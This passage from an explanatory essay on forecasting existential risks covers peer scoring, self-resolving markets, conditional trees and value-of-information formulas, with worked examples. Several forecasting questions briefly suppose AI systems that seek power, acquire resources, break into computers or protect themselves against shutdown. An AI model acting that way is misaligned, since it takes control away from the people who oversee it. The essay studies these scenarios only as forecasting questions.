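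Participants in the experiment predicted the answers of a separate panel of experts, rather than two teams predicting each other. The researchers scored that panel against real outcomes, but in a tournament about extinction no group could be scored that way. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 ways to score unverifiable answers, makes a similar criticism. If participants assumed that superforecasters would be nearly right, they had more reason to look for the truth than if they had been predicting people like themselves.

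Participants were also not very good at predicting the panel. The reciprocal group's median forecast of new cases in India was about 122,000, close to the control group's 117,000, while the superforecasters' was 75,000. The method depends on people reporting their own best guess, and people who don't know how the panel differs from them can do little better than that. Nuclear specialists who have argued with one another for twenty years would find it much easier to guess their colleagues' answers without thinking about the question. The experiment also included no rare events, no conditional forecasts and no horizon longer than a month.

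### Ranking pandemic policies

Karger and colleagues' other study used two real teams of about a dozen forecasters each, all with excellent records. In the summer of 2020, the teams spent two weeks forecasting US deaths from COVID-19, first assuming no new policy and then assuming, for each of eleven policies and two bundles, that the government adopted it immediately. For the first four days, the forecasters worked alone and could not see message boards or their team's forecasts.

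The teams ranked the policies similarly. The rank correlation between their median estimates of lives saved in 2020 was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It fell to 0.60 for the optimistic ends of the forecasts and 0.74 for the pessimistic ends. In the forecasts, a three-week stay-at-home order was the best single policy, and a federal mask mandate would have saved about 30,000 lives. The best bundle combined these two with free masks and would have saved more than 40,000 lives, fewer than the total from adding up each policy's separate savings.

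The agreement shows that the procedure gives stable answers, but not that the answers are right. Later research supported the teams' view that banning gatherings of more than 50 people and tracing contacts were among the weaker measures, but found little evidence that stay-at-home orders, which the teams ranked highest, were effective. Karger and colleagues think that may be because governments' actual orders were looser than the one in the question. Astral Codex Ten points out that even a perfect match with the best research might only show that the forecasters had read the same paper.

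The study also included two forecasts that can be compared with actual outcomes. The forecasters' combined median was 280,000 US deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were just under 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Readers could not have told from the forecasters' close agreement about policies that they had underestimated the epidemic.

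In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. For several policies, the forecast was only about 5% to 10% below the baseline, so a distortion of that size could be larger than the estimated effect, though it is small if the aim is to rank policies. The estimated effect wouldn't change if misreporting shifted the baseline and the policy forecast equally, but the survey doesn't show whether it did.

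### Other ways to reward honesty without an outcome

Economists and computer scientists have looked for payment rules under which people earn the most by answering honestly, even when their opinions differ. Under the psychologist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, people give both their own answer and a prediction of the share of others who will give each answer. They earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of specialists say that a communications network would cut nuclear risk by at least a fifth, but the group's average prediction was that 20% would. Anyone who said yes earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and anyone who said no earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

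People have a reason to answer honestly because they treat their own opinion as evidence that others share it. They expect their true opinion to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and therefore to earn the most. This argument assumes that everyone started from the same beliefs, and the method requires a large group and a fixed list of answers. In a study of long-term energy prices that Lehmann reviews, experts would have earned a high score for forecasting that the price of oil in Australia would rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more. They would have lost money for forecasting anything in between, which makes no sense as a measure of accuracy.

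Most experiments on the truth serum told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". It does make people more honest, but honest answers earn the most only if everyone else is honest and the theory's assumptions hold.

In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, people report only their own judgment. The organizer converts each report into a forecast of a colleague's report, then scores that forecast against what the colleague reports. Suppose 20% of dangers are serious, and a reviewer finds the evidence alarming 80% of the time if a danger is serious and 20% of the time if it isn't. A reviewer who is alarmed should then expect a 50% chance that a colleague is alarmed too, and one who is not alarmed should expect a 23.5% chance. Under the Brier rule, an alarmed reviewer who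 says so expects a penalty of 0.50, and one who claims not to be alarmed expects 0.64.

However, if every reviewer reports that nothing is alarming, the penalty is only 0.11, compared with an average of 0.40 when everyone is honest. So reviewers of a rare danger would earn the most by agreeing to deny it. Lehmann describes an experiment in which people repeatedly played a simple game of this kind and quickly settled on false reports that paid better. A group paid a flat fee was more truthful, although telling the truth in that game took no effort. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) adds that the method fails if a person's private evidence does not help predict the report that the organizer uses to score them, because a constant answer then does at least as well as an honest one.

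Surrogate scoring rules use other people's forecasts to guess whether the event happened, then correct the score for errors in that guess. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, classify them as close relatives of proxy scoring rules, which score a forecast by its distance from the crowd's. Suppose the guess is wrong 20% of the time in either direction, and a forecaster gave the event a 10% chance. The ordinary Brier penalty is 1.62 if the event happened and 0.02 if it didn't. The surrogate penalty for a guess that it happened is

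(0.8 × 1.62 − 0.2 × 0.02) / 0.6 ≈ 2.15

and for a guess that it didn't,

(0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 1.62) / 0.6 ≈ −0.51

If the event didn't happen, the forecaster gets the second penalty 80% of the time and the first penalty 20% of the time. The average penalty is 0.02, the same as if the organizer had known the truth. The correction only works if the organizer knows how often the guesses are wrong. For sports results, researchers can estimate this from many similar questions, but nobody knows how often a crowd is wrong about human extinction.

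The evidence for proxy scoring is more encouraging. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017) set out the idea for uses such as weather services and geopolitical forecasting. Lehmann reports an experiment by Atanasov and others on low-probability events, in which proxy scoring improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. Proxy scores can also help find good forecasters early. In one set of tournament data, scoring unresolved questions by proxy and resolved ones by outcome identified skilled forecasters better than past results alone. In another set, the proxy scores predicted accuracy poorly.

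### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, proposed a market in which the last forecast replaces the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and submit their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, judged by the final one. If a trader moves the forecast from g to f and the final forecast is r, the payment is

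r × ln(f/g) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − f)/(1 − g))

A trader who lowers the forecast of a catastrophe from 5% to 3% gains 0.010 if the market closes at 2%, and loses 0.011 if it closes at 6%.

The final trader has seen more evidence than anyone else, so their forecast is the best available substitute for the truth. Earlier traders might still exaggerate to sway that forecast, but their influence fades as more people add independent evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that if enough traders come between each forecaster and the last one, everyone does best by being honest when the others are. Traders who all repeat the same number earn nothing, since none of them improves on the previous forecast.

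Their formula also gives the number of traders the market needs. If each trader's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time, 45 later traders guarantee that a trader's expectation of the final forecast is within one percentage point of their own belief. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, the number rises to 149. A one-point distortion would be as large as the median superforecaster's estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2045. Reducing the distortion to a tenth of a point takes 71 traders with the better evidence and 262 with the worse. These are upper limits, so fewer might be enough. But the traders' evidence has to be independent, and most people who study extinction risks read the same few arguments.

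Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market in an experiment. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), which considers the market for a related problem, lists four worrying assumptions. Traders must agree on how likely every possible piece of evidence is, must not care about the outcome, must not influence it, and must each take part exactly once. An arms-control campaigner forecasting the benefits of a treaty breaks at least the second assumption, and probably the third if governments read the results. Lehmann describes two earlier experiments with simpler self-resolving markets. In one, they estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as ordinary markets, but many participants failed a test of whether they understood the rules. In the other, with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and none of them beat chance on yes-or-no questions.

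Other recent designs remain largely theoretical. *Evidence Markets* (2026) lets traders submit evidence as well as forecasts, so the record behind the final price includes both. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money market settled by a random draw, with odds equal to the final price. If the market closed at 30%, the "yes" side would have a 30% chance of winning, whatever the truth was. The paper argues that participants can be induced to share what they know and trade as if the true answer would settle the market, but concedes that its reasoning is not fully formal.

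Most of the new tests involve AI systems. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* scored language models' forecasts against a combination of other models' forecasts, which was moved away from 50% to make it more confident. The scores correlated strongly with accuracy once the questions resolved. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applied peer prediction to language models' answers, rewarding an answer for helping another model predict a third model's answer. Accuracy can only be checked on questions that have resolved, so neither paper shows that the scores work for outcomes decades away. Lehmann found one study that claimed to test peer prediction for long-term forecasting, but its participants did worse than random guessing. He concluded that the evidence for these methods was too weak to recommend any of them for policy yet.

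### Predicting people and judging risks

If predicting other forecasters' answers well is a sign of skill, tournaments could give more weight to the people who do it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the XPT participants most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Scoring participants by how well they predicted the others would therefore favor those who thought the risk was lower.

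This isn't good evidence that the lower estimates are right, because forecasters earn the money by predicting the group's median, whether or not they agree with it. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone far from the median is likely to predict it badly, even if their own view is correct. Someone who believes the risk is 20% and expects the median to be 10% will get a poor score when it turns out to be 1%. A better forecaster with the same belief would get a perfect score by predicting a median of 1%, while still thinking the group was wrong.

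In the nuclear survey, Williams and colleagues examined participants' reciprocal scores, expertise, background and views on disputed issues as possible influences on their forecasts. Reciprocal scores have the same limitation there. A specialist who predicts other specialists' forecasts well has shown that they know what the field thinks, but the field's forecasts could all be too high or too low.

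### When 23% of a panel became a 23% chance

In 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. FRI initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. In fact, the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario.

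Critics in an online forum pointed out that these are different quantities. Let p be a respondent's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and b the share that would choose it if progress weren't. The respondent should expect a share of

p × a + (1 − p) × b

With p = 23%, a = 90% and b = 20%, the expected share is 36%. Read in the other direction, an answer of 23% is compatible with quite different beliefs:

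| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress is not rapid | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The two quantities are certain to match only if the respondent expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. The best answer also depends on the scoring formula. LEAP used squared error, which rewards reporting the average, 36% in the example. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely of the two cases. Few people filling in a long survey would work this out, and one superforecaster later admitted answering the wrong question. Some of the published answers are therefore probably shares and others probabilities, and there is no way to tell from the data which are which.

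FRI corrected the wording but defended the question. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but FRI can score forecasts of what the panel will say. Karger also argued that the panel's collective judgment deserves more trust than any individual's. Even if a stubborn panelist will say "rapid" whatever happens, that person's forecast of what the others will say is still useful. FRI added that the report's main findings rested on several kinds of evidence, and the critics agreed that the mistake affected only one of 18 questions.

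The defense is reasonable for scoring, because the panelists of 2030 will have seen what happened, so their verdict contains information that two teams predicting each other today don't have. But a verdict that is easy to score can be a poor measure of how much a policy would help. Suppose a policy halves the chance of some AI disaster, from 5% to 2.5%, and experts' later verdicts are as error-prone as in the example, with 90% recognizing a real disaster and 20% reporting one that didn't happen. The expected share reporting a disaster falls from 23.5% to 21.75%, so a 50% reduction in risk looks like a reduction of about 7%.

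One critic suggested also asking respondents for their own probability, and then what share of the panel they think would agree with them if they turned out to be right. FRI could score the second answer and report the first without scoring it.

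## Can questions that resolve sooner stand in for the catastrophe?

Peer scoring gives forecasters quick feedback, but that feedback is based only on other people's opinions. To score forecasts against events, organizers can ask a question that resolves sooner, such as whether an AI disaster will happen by 2030, and treat the answer as evidence about extinction by 2100. The early question has to be a crux, meaning that its answer would change someone's forecast of the later one. McCaslin and colleagues designed conditional trees to find such questions and tested the method on the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

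### Building a conditional tree

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, one at a time, for about an hour each. By default, an interview followed these steps:

1. The interviewee estimated the probability of the ultimate question, U.
2. They listed events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, that had at least a 10% chance, and that would raise their estimate a lot.
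3. They chose the best event, or combined several, and estimated U again on the assumption that it happened.
4. They did the same for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, moving along one path of growing danger.

People who expected rapid progress in AI could choose earlier dates. If someone thought extinction very likely, the interviewer might ask for events that would lower the estimate. Although the interviewers had offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions, they noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over more likely but duller ones.

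The research team then turned the events into 75 questions with definite answers, often by replacing an idea with something measurable. For example, one expert's event was the arrival of AI that plans and understands its strategic position, as the researcher Joe Carlsmith had defined it. The team asked whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such an AI existed.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, estimating P(C), the chance that the event would happen, and P(U|C). P(U|not C) follows from the coherence rule. The researchers used these quick answers to help cut the list to 13 questions from the interviews. The superforecasters then rated those 13 again and were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts each rated three or six questions chosen at random from a similar list.

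To build a full tree, seven of the superforecasters considered four high-scoring questions together. They gave each of the 16 possible combinations of yes-or-no answers a probability and a forecast of U. Their average forecast of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four warning signs appeared, and 0.3 times as high if none did. Considering the questions together matters because the answers to two questions may provide the same information, in which case the second answer adds little.

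### How much an answer is worth

The researchers ranked questions by value of information (VOI), which measures how much a forecaster expects an answer to change their forecast. The calculation starts from a standard measure of the distance between a new forecast p′ and an old one p, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p′, p) = p′ × log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) × log((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

If the new forecast is right, D is the average gain in logarithmic score from switching to it. VOI averages D over the two possible answers:

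VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Someone who is nearly certain that extinction won't happen has little left to learn, so their VOI is tiny for every question. To compare people with different starting points, McCaslin and colleagues divide by the largest VOI the person could get, which is the value of learning the answer to U itself. This maximum is the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty:

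H(p) = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

POM VOI = VOI / H(P(U))

POM VOI, the percentage of maximum VOI, is the share of the person's uncertainty about U that they expect the answer to remove.

Suppose a forecaster gives U a 1% chance and a crux a 10% chance, and would raise U to 4% if the crux happened. Using logarithms to base 2, which give answers in bits:

P(U|not C) = (0.01 − 0.1 × 0.04) / 0.9 ≈ 0.67%

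VOI = 0.1 × 0.0374 + 0.9 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.0046 bits

POM VOI = 0.0046 / 0.0808 ≈ 5.6%

The crux quadruples the risk if it happens, but it removes less than 6% of the uncertainty. There is a 90% chance that it won't happen, and then the forecast falls only from 1% to 0.67%. Even if every route to extinction passed through a crux with a 10% chance, so that P(U|C) was 10% and P(U|not C) was zero, the crux would remove only 42% of the uncertainty.

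If the crux in the example happens, the forecaster becomes less certain, because 4% is further from zero than 1% is. The entropy triples, from 0.081 to 0.242 bits. In a note in their technical appendix, McCaslin and colleagues equate D for a "yes" answer with the fall in entropy after that answer. That can't be right here, since D is positive and the entropy rises. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) prove in *CruxBench* that the two are equal only when averaged over both answers. The error doesn't affect the ratings, which use that average.

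Unlike VOI, the earlier evidence ratio of Karger and colleagues doesn't account for how likely the event is. It divides the gap between the average forecasts under the two answers by the spread among forecasters who assume the same answer. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would score well on this ratio, but Karger and colleagues give it as an example of an event with a chance below 1 in 100,000, so forecasters would almost certainly learn nothing from a question about it. They advise question-writers to look for events that are both informative and reasonably likely, such as small naval clashes in the South China Sea.

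Value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same idea to two people who disagree. Their disagreement is how much each would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. VOD is their disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect once the answer is known. That expectation weights each answer by its probability, using the geometric mean of the odds from their two estimates of P(C).

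Suppose an expert puts U at 10% and a superforecaster puts it at 1%. The expert gives a crux a 50% chance, and would move to 18% if it happened and 2% if it didn't. The superforecaster gives it a 5% chance, and would move to 12% or 0.42%. Learning whether it happened would remove about 88% of their expected disagreement, because they mostly disagree about whether it will happen. Other questions can inform both people without bringing them closer together. Suppose both give another event an even chance, and each would raise their forecast by half if it happened and halve it if it didn't. Learning the answer would remove 4.5% of the expert's uncertainty and 2.4% of the superforecaster's, but their disagreement would grow by about 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute has also looked for cruxes with groups chosen for their opposing views.

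### What the raters valued

The table gives the average POM VOI for some of the questions. The last two were popular questions on forecasting platforms, included for comparison.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't reduce the danger | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems deny many people their money, vote or freedom of movement | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
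| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts expect extinction-level pathogens to become cheap and practical soon | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
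| AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI matches human intelligence | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

In the superforecasters' ratings, the interview questions with a 2030 deadline were on average nine times as informative as popular platform questions with the same deadline (p = 0.025). Those with later deadlines were eleven times as informative, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). One of the researchers also compared 31 of the interviewees' ideas about alignment with the platforms' questions, and judged that existing questions fully or mostly captured only two of them.

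The nine-fold advantage is weaker than it looks. The 3.55% score for AI systems denying people their rights comes largely from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. By the formula, that person's score is 25%, and the other seven average about 0.5%. Without that answer, the advantage would fall to about six-fold. The highest score, 6.34%, also comes largely from one person. After correction for the number of comparisons, no question in either group scored significantly higher than any other.

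The comparison also favors the interviews because most of the 13 questions had passed a filter for high value, while the researchers chose the platform questions for popularity. The superforecasters rated two questions picked at random from the bottom half of the original list at 0.02% and 0.26%, so one scored below most of the popular questions and the other above most of them. The nine-fold figure therefore mostly describes questions that passed the filter, rather than typical interview questions. The filter was also unreliable. In the one-minute round, every superforecaster's answers implied that the question about deep-learning revenue had no value, but after longer thought they ranked it second among the 2030 questions.

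Superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harms, while experts gave their two highest scores to questions about alignment. The experts' third-highest score, out of 13 questions, went to one of the two platform questions they rated, on AI matching human intelligence. But only four to six experts rated each question, so these preferences may not hold in a larger group.

For the experts, questions with a 2030 deadline scored 0.63% on average, compared with 5.9% for later ones (p = 0.043). By their own estimates, most of the information that would change their minds won't be available for decades. For the superforecasters, the seven interview questions with a 2030 deadline scored 8.5% in total. If the information from each question simply added up, learning all seven answers would leave more than 90% of the uncertainty about extinction.

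### Can language models find the cruxes?

The method takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues conducted more than 20 interviews and wrote 75 questions. The experts were happy to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards. The researchers suggest shorter interviews, fewer questions per interview and some help from language models.

In a small trial at the 2023 Manifest forecasting conference, half of the participants wrote cruxes for hard questions, such as what share of the world's married couples would be same-sex in 2050. The other half made forecasts to judge these cruxes and others written by a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task, without knowing which were which. The model's cruxes scored higher on average, according to *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post based on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal.

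These scores measured how much people expected to learn, whereas Dai and colleagues measured how much opinion moved when an answer arrived. They took 293 resolved questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and asked eight language models to propose one crux for each that would resolve within a given 30-day window. They compared the average market price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved with the average in the 24 hours after. The best model's cruxes moved prices by an average of 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for moments chosen at random and 0.129 for the largest move in each window. Only three models clearly beat random timing. The strongest model dated from early 2026, and newer ones may do better, since scores rose with general ability.

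Small differences in a question's wording had large effects on how much its answer moved the market. For a market on whether jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, one model generated a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect. Another generated a question about whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and moved it by 0.002 bits, because traders had already reacted to the arrests.

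*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber et al., 2026) tested whether models can tell in advance what their own forecasts will depend on. A model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times, and the researchers listed the factual questions on which its forecasts disagreed. They also had the model predict these questions beforehand from the same scouting reports. The two lists overlapped less than if all the questions had been pooled and split at random into two lists, so the model's predictions were systematically about other things. For one game, it predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts disagreed about how many times Iowa State had won the ball from an earlier opponent. The result was similar for 15 events on Metaculus, although there the model predicted the questions without the news it would use to forecast.

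People in a conditional-tree interview have a similar task, naming events they think would change their minds. They may be better at it than the models were, but a high VOI score doesn't show that, because the score comes from their predictions about themselves.

### Comparing people's whole models

Another weakness of having everyone rate the same list of cruxes is that people may not think in the same terms. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* proposes comparing people's entire models. Each person breaks U into the events that matter to them, breaks those into further events, and assigns probabilities at every level. Each then forecasts using the other's breakdown as well as their own.

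For example, Arjun might treat several questions about how governments handle crises as one question about whether institutions are competent, while Bernice might think that each crisis depends on different things. A survey of both on the same list of questions would show that they rate the questions differently, but not why. Forecasting on each other's trees would show whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or whether two events tend to happen together. It might also reveal a factor that one of them had never considered. The post argues that this is most useful for new technologies, where experts disagree about causes and there is little history to go on.

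The post scores cruxes with a formula like VOI, but it doesn't require people's answers to obey the coherence rule. The formula relies on the same reasoning as Molly's earlier argument, that an event probably matters if thinking about it moves the forecast. As a result, an irrelevant question can score well. Suppose someone starts at 10%, thinks about an event, and then forecasts 13% both if it happens and if it doesn't. The event has no bearing on U, but scoring both answers against the original 10% gives it a POM VOI of 1.4%, slightly above the superforecasters' score for extinction-level pathogens. The forecast rose only because the person thought for longer, and any other question might have had the same effect. McCaslin and colleagues avoid this problem by deriving P(U|not C) from the other answers.

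The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a looser version of the same idea, based partly on techniques from US intelligence work. Analysts split a strategic issue into the forces that drive it, choose events or statistics that show how each force is changing, and ask forecasters to predict them. Managers, analysts and subject experts then interpret the forecasts as a set, and may turn them into a report or an index. This takes much less work than a conditional tree. But unless someone states how far each answer should move the overall forecast, nobody can calculate which questions are worth asking or see exactly where two analysts differ.

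### The link that nobody scores

In 2030, an organizer will be able to score everyone's forecasts of an early question, but not their forecasts of how its answer would change the probability of extinction. Suppose two forecasters both put extinction (U) at 1% and the crux, a serious AI incident, at 10%. One thinks the incident would show that AI is dangerous, and would raise U to 4%. The other thinks it would frighten governments into acting, and would lower U to 0.5%. If the incident happens, both get the same score, but one now thinks extinction is eight times as likely as the other does. Their scores give no reason to prefer either forecast of extinction, because those forecasts now depend entirely on what each thought the incident would mean, which nobody has scored.

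Real forecasts have conflicted in the same way. In the tree study, the experts thought that AI systems denying people their rights by 2030 would almost double the risk of extinction. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that such a warning might reduce the risk by making leaders take the danger seriously. The institute replied that only a handful of experts had answered and that this kind of incident might not provoke a useful response. It added that in another of its studies, a group that included many of the same experts would have become less worried after a series of incidents that killed many people or did great damage. Whether an incident raises or lowers the forecast risk may therefore depend on the type of incident or on which few people happened to answer.

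Accuracy on early questions is still some evidence, because someone who repeatedly forecasts AI progress well probably understands the technology better, and that understanding may help with the distant question. But the link between an early event and extinction also depends on things that questions about revenue or test scores don't measure, such as whether a highly capable AI would turn against people and whether anyone could stop it. In the XPT, short-run accuracy gave no reason to favor either the worried or the unworried forecasters. Karger and colleagues, who first proposed the approach, acknowledged that no one yet knows how fast the predictive links weaken over time. They also had no objective way to check whether experts were picking the right warning signs.

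Researchers can test links between nearer events. If a forecaster says that an incident by 2030 would double the chance of a power-seeking AI by 2050, researchers can score the forecast in 2050 for whichever case occurred, incident or no incident. They can also test the method on questions that resolve quickly, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done with baseball games. The Polymarket study provides some direct evidence that early answers improve forecasts of later outcomes. When Dai and colleagues told other models how the best model's cruxes had resolved, those models' average squared error in forecasting the final outcome fell from 0.198 to 0.176.

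However, those studies can average over many outcomes, whereas human extinction has only one. Only one branch of each crux happens, so the VOI of a single crux can't be observed. In the worked example, the forecast would move by 0.037 bits if the crux happened and by 0.0009 if it didn't, and neither is the true VOI of 0.0046. Dai and colleagues get around this by averaging over hundreds of questions.

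In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues posted a series of questions on Metaculus, where a wider group could forecast the links. The series contains the ultimate question, four of the most informative tree questions and a conditional pair linking each of the four to extinction by 2100. With more forecasters, the estimates should depend less on any one unusual answer. But Metaculus can't score the pairs until the ultimate question resolves, so the links remain unscored, as they were in the study.

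The researchers also posted the questions on Manifold, but the top-scoring one changed. The original required both a million deaths from AI and an inadequate response. The Manifold version is about whether the response would be inadequate if the deaths occurred. A forecaster could reasonably give the original a 1% chance and the Manifold version an 80% chance, so putting the 80% into the VOI formula as P(C) would give a meaningless result.

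### When an early question becomes a target

A government that can't observe the risk of extinction may want to judge its policies by the early questions, but preventing a crux lowers the risk only if the crux is a step on the way to extinction. Suppose the risk is 1%, the crux has a 10% chance, and P(U|not C) is 0.67%. A policy that prevents the crux then appears to cut the risk by a third. If the crux is just a symptom, like a high score on the virology test discussed earlier, the risk stays at 1%.

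Some of the tree questions would be easy to influence without making anyone safer. One would resolve "yes" if leaders of alignment research groups thought their work had achieved little by 2030 and no paper from a list of those groups had won an outstanding-paper prize at a major machine-learning conference. A "yes" would be a bad sign, but a single prize would make the question resolve "no", whatever the leaders thought.

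The question about power-seeking AI could even reward dangerous behavior. It resolves "yes" if developers try to disable a costly system after it does something like acquiring resources or breaking into computers. If this did not happen by 2050, the experts would multiply their forecasts of extinction by about 0.6 on average, which would lower their average forecast from 17% to about 10%. But a company could help bring about a "no" by leaving such systems running. A law that forced companies to shut them down would probably reduce the danger, even though it would make a "yes" more likely.

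Forecasters can allow for this if organizers ask for the link again under each policy, as well as the chance of the early event. Take the same crux, and a policy that halves its chance to 5%. If the links stay the same, the risk of extinction falls from 1% to about 0.83%:

0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.67% ≈ 0.83%

If the policy only hides half of the incidents, the futures without a visible incident now include some dangerous ones. P(U|not C) rises to 0.84%, and the total risk is 1%, as before:

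0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.84% ≈ 1%

Either way, 5% is the right forecast for the early question, and it earns the same score.

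## Do forecasters' conditional estimates actually differ?

Conditional forecasts can help compare policies only if the forecasts change with the policy. A forecaster might give the same probability of catastrophe under every condition. Forecasters' estimates might also change by very different amounts, or in opposite directions, so a policy's estimated effect would depend on whom the researchers asked. And the changes between conditions might be no larger than those caused by rewording a question or asking it again.

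### How far a condition moves the forecast

Experts give very different forecasts when the conditions are different enough. In the ninth wave of LEAP, the May and June 2026 survey described earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about dates before 2100. The table gives the median expert's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, after slow and rapid AI progress.

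| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, but the experts expected the difference to last. Between 2050 and 2100, their median forecast rises by five points after rapid progress and by one point after slow progress.

The assumed speed of AI progress seems to have changed experts' estimates of AI risk but not of other risks. With rapid progress, the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, with about 10 points from AI and five from other causes. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If the risk from AI is 2% in that scenario, the total is nearly 7%, which again leaves about five points for other causes. Experts who were simply more alarmed by one scenario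 would probably have raised their estimates of every risk.

The pace of AI is not a policy, though, and any single law would probably make a much smaller difference than the one between these two scenarios. Narrower conditions often change forecasts very little. In the nuclear survey described earlier, assuming a conflict between India and Pakistan did not change the median superforecaster's estimate, and about 40% of specialists thought ratifying the test-ban treaty would make no difference.

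### Two months of argument about AI

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how conditions change different people's forecasts. In this project, mentioned earlier, 22 people with opposing views of AI debated its risks for two months. Eleven were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction caused by AI below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organizers expected to put the risk above 10%. The organizers found many of the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because the organizers chose people for their disagreement, the results describe two camps rather than the range of expert opinion.

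The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each skeptic had a video call with someone from the other group to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The researchers turned the best of about 250 ideas into 33 quick questions, which participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four longer ones that took about an hour. As in the conditional-tree study, participants forecast each event and the risk if it happened, and the researchers derived the risk if it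 didn't.

The discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public responded to the release of GPT-4, not to the discussion. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement, since each group could summarize the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. Skeptics tended to list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to list everything that would have to go right for it to survive, and each group found its combination improbable.

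Of the 37 questions, 17 had no value of information for the median skeptic and seven had none for the median concerned participant. Six had none for either, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030. Some of these questions failed because of their wording. Both groups cared whether AI systems tend to seek resources and protect themselves, but a question about four published demonstrations of this did not change their forecasts. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

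### What the best crux would settle

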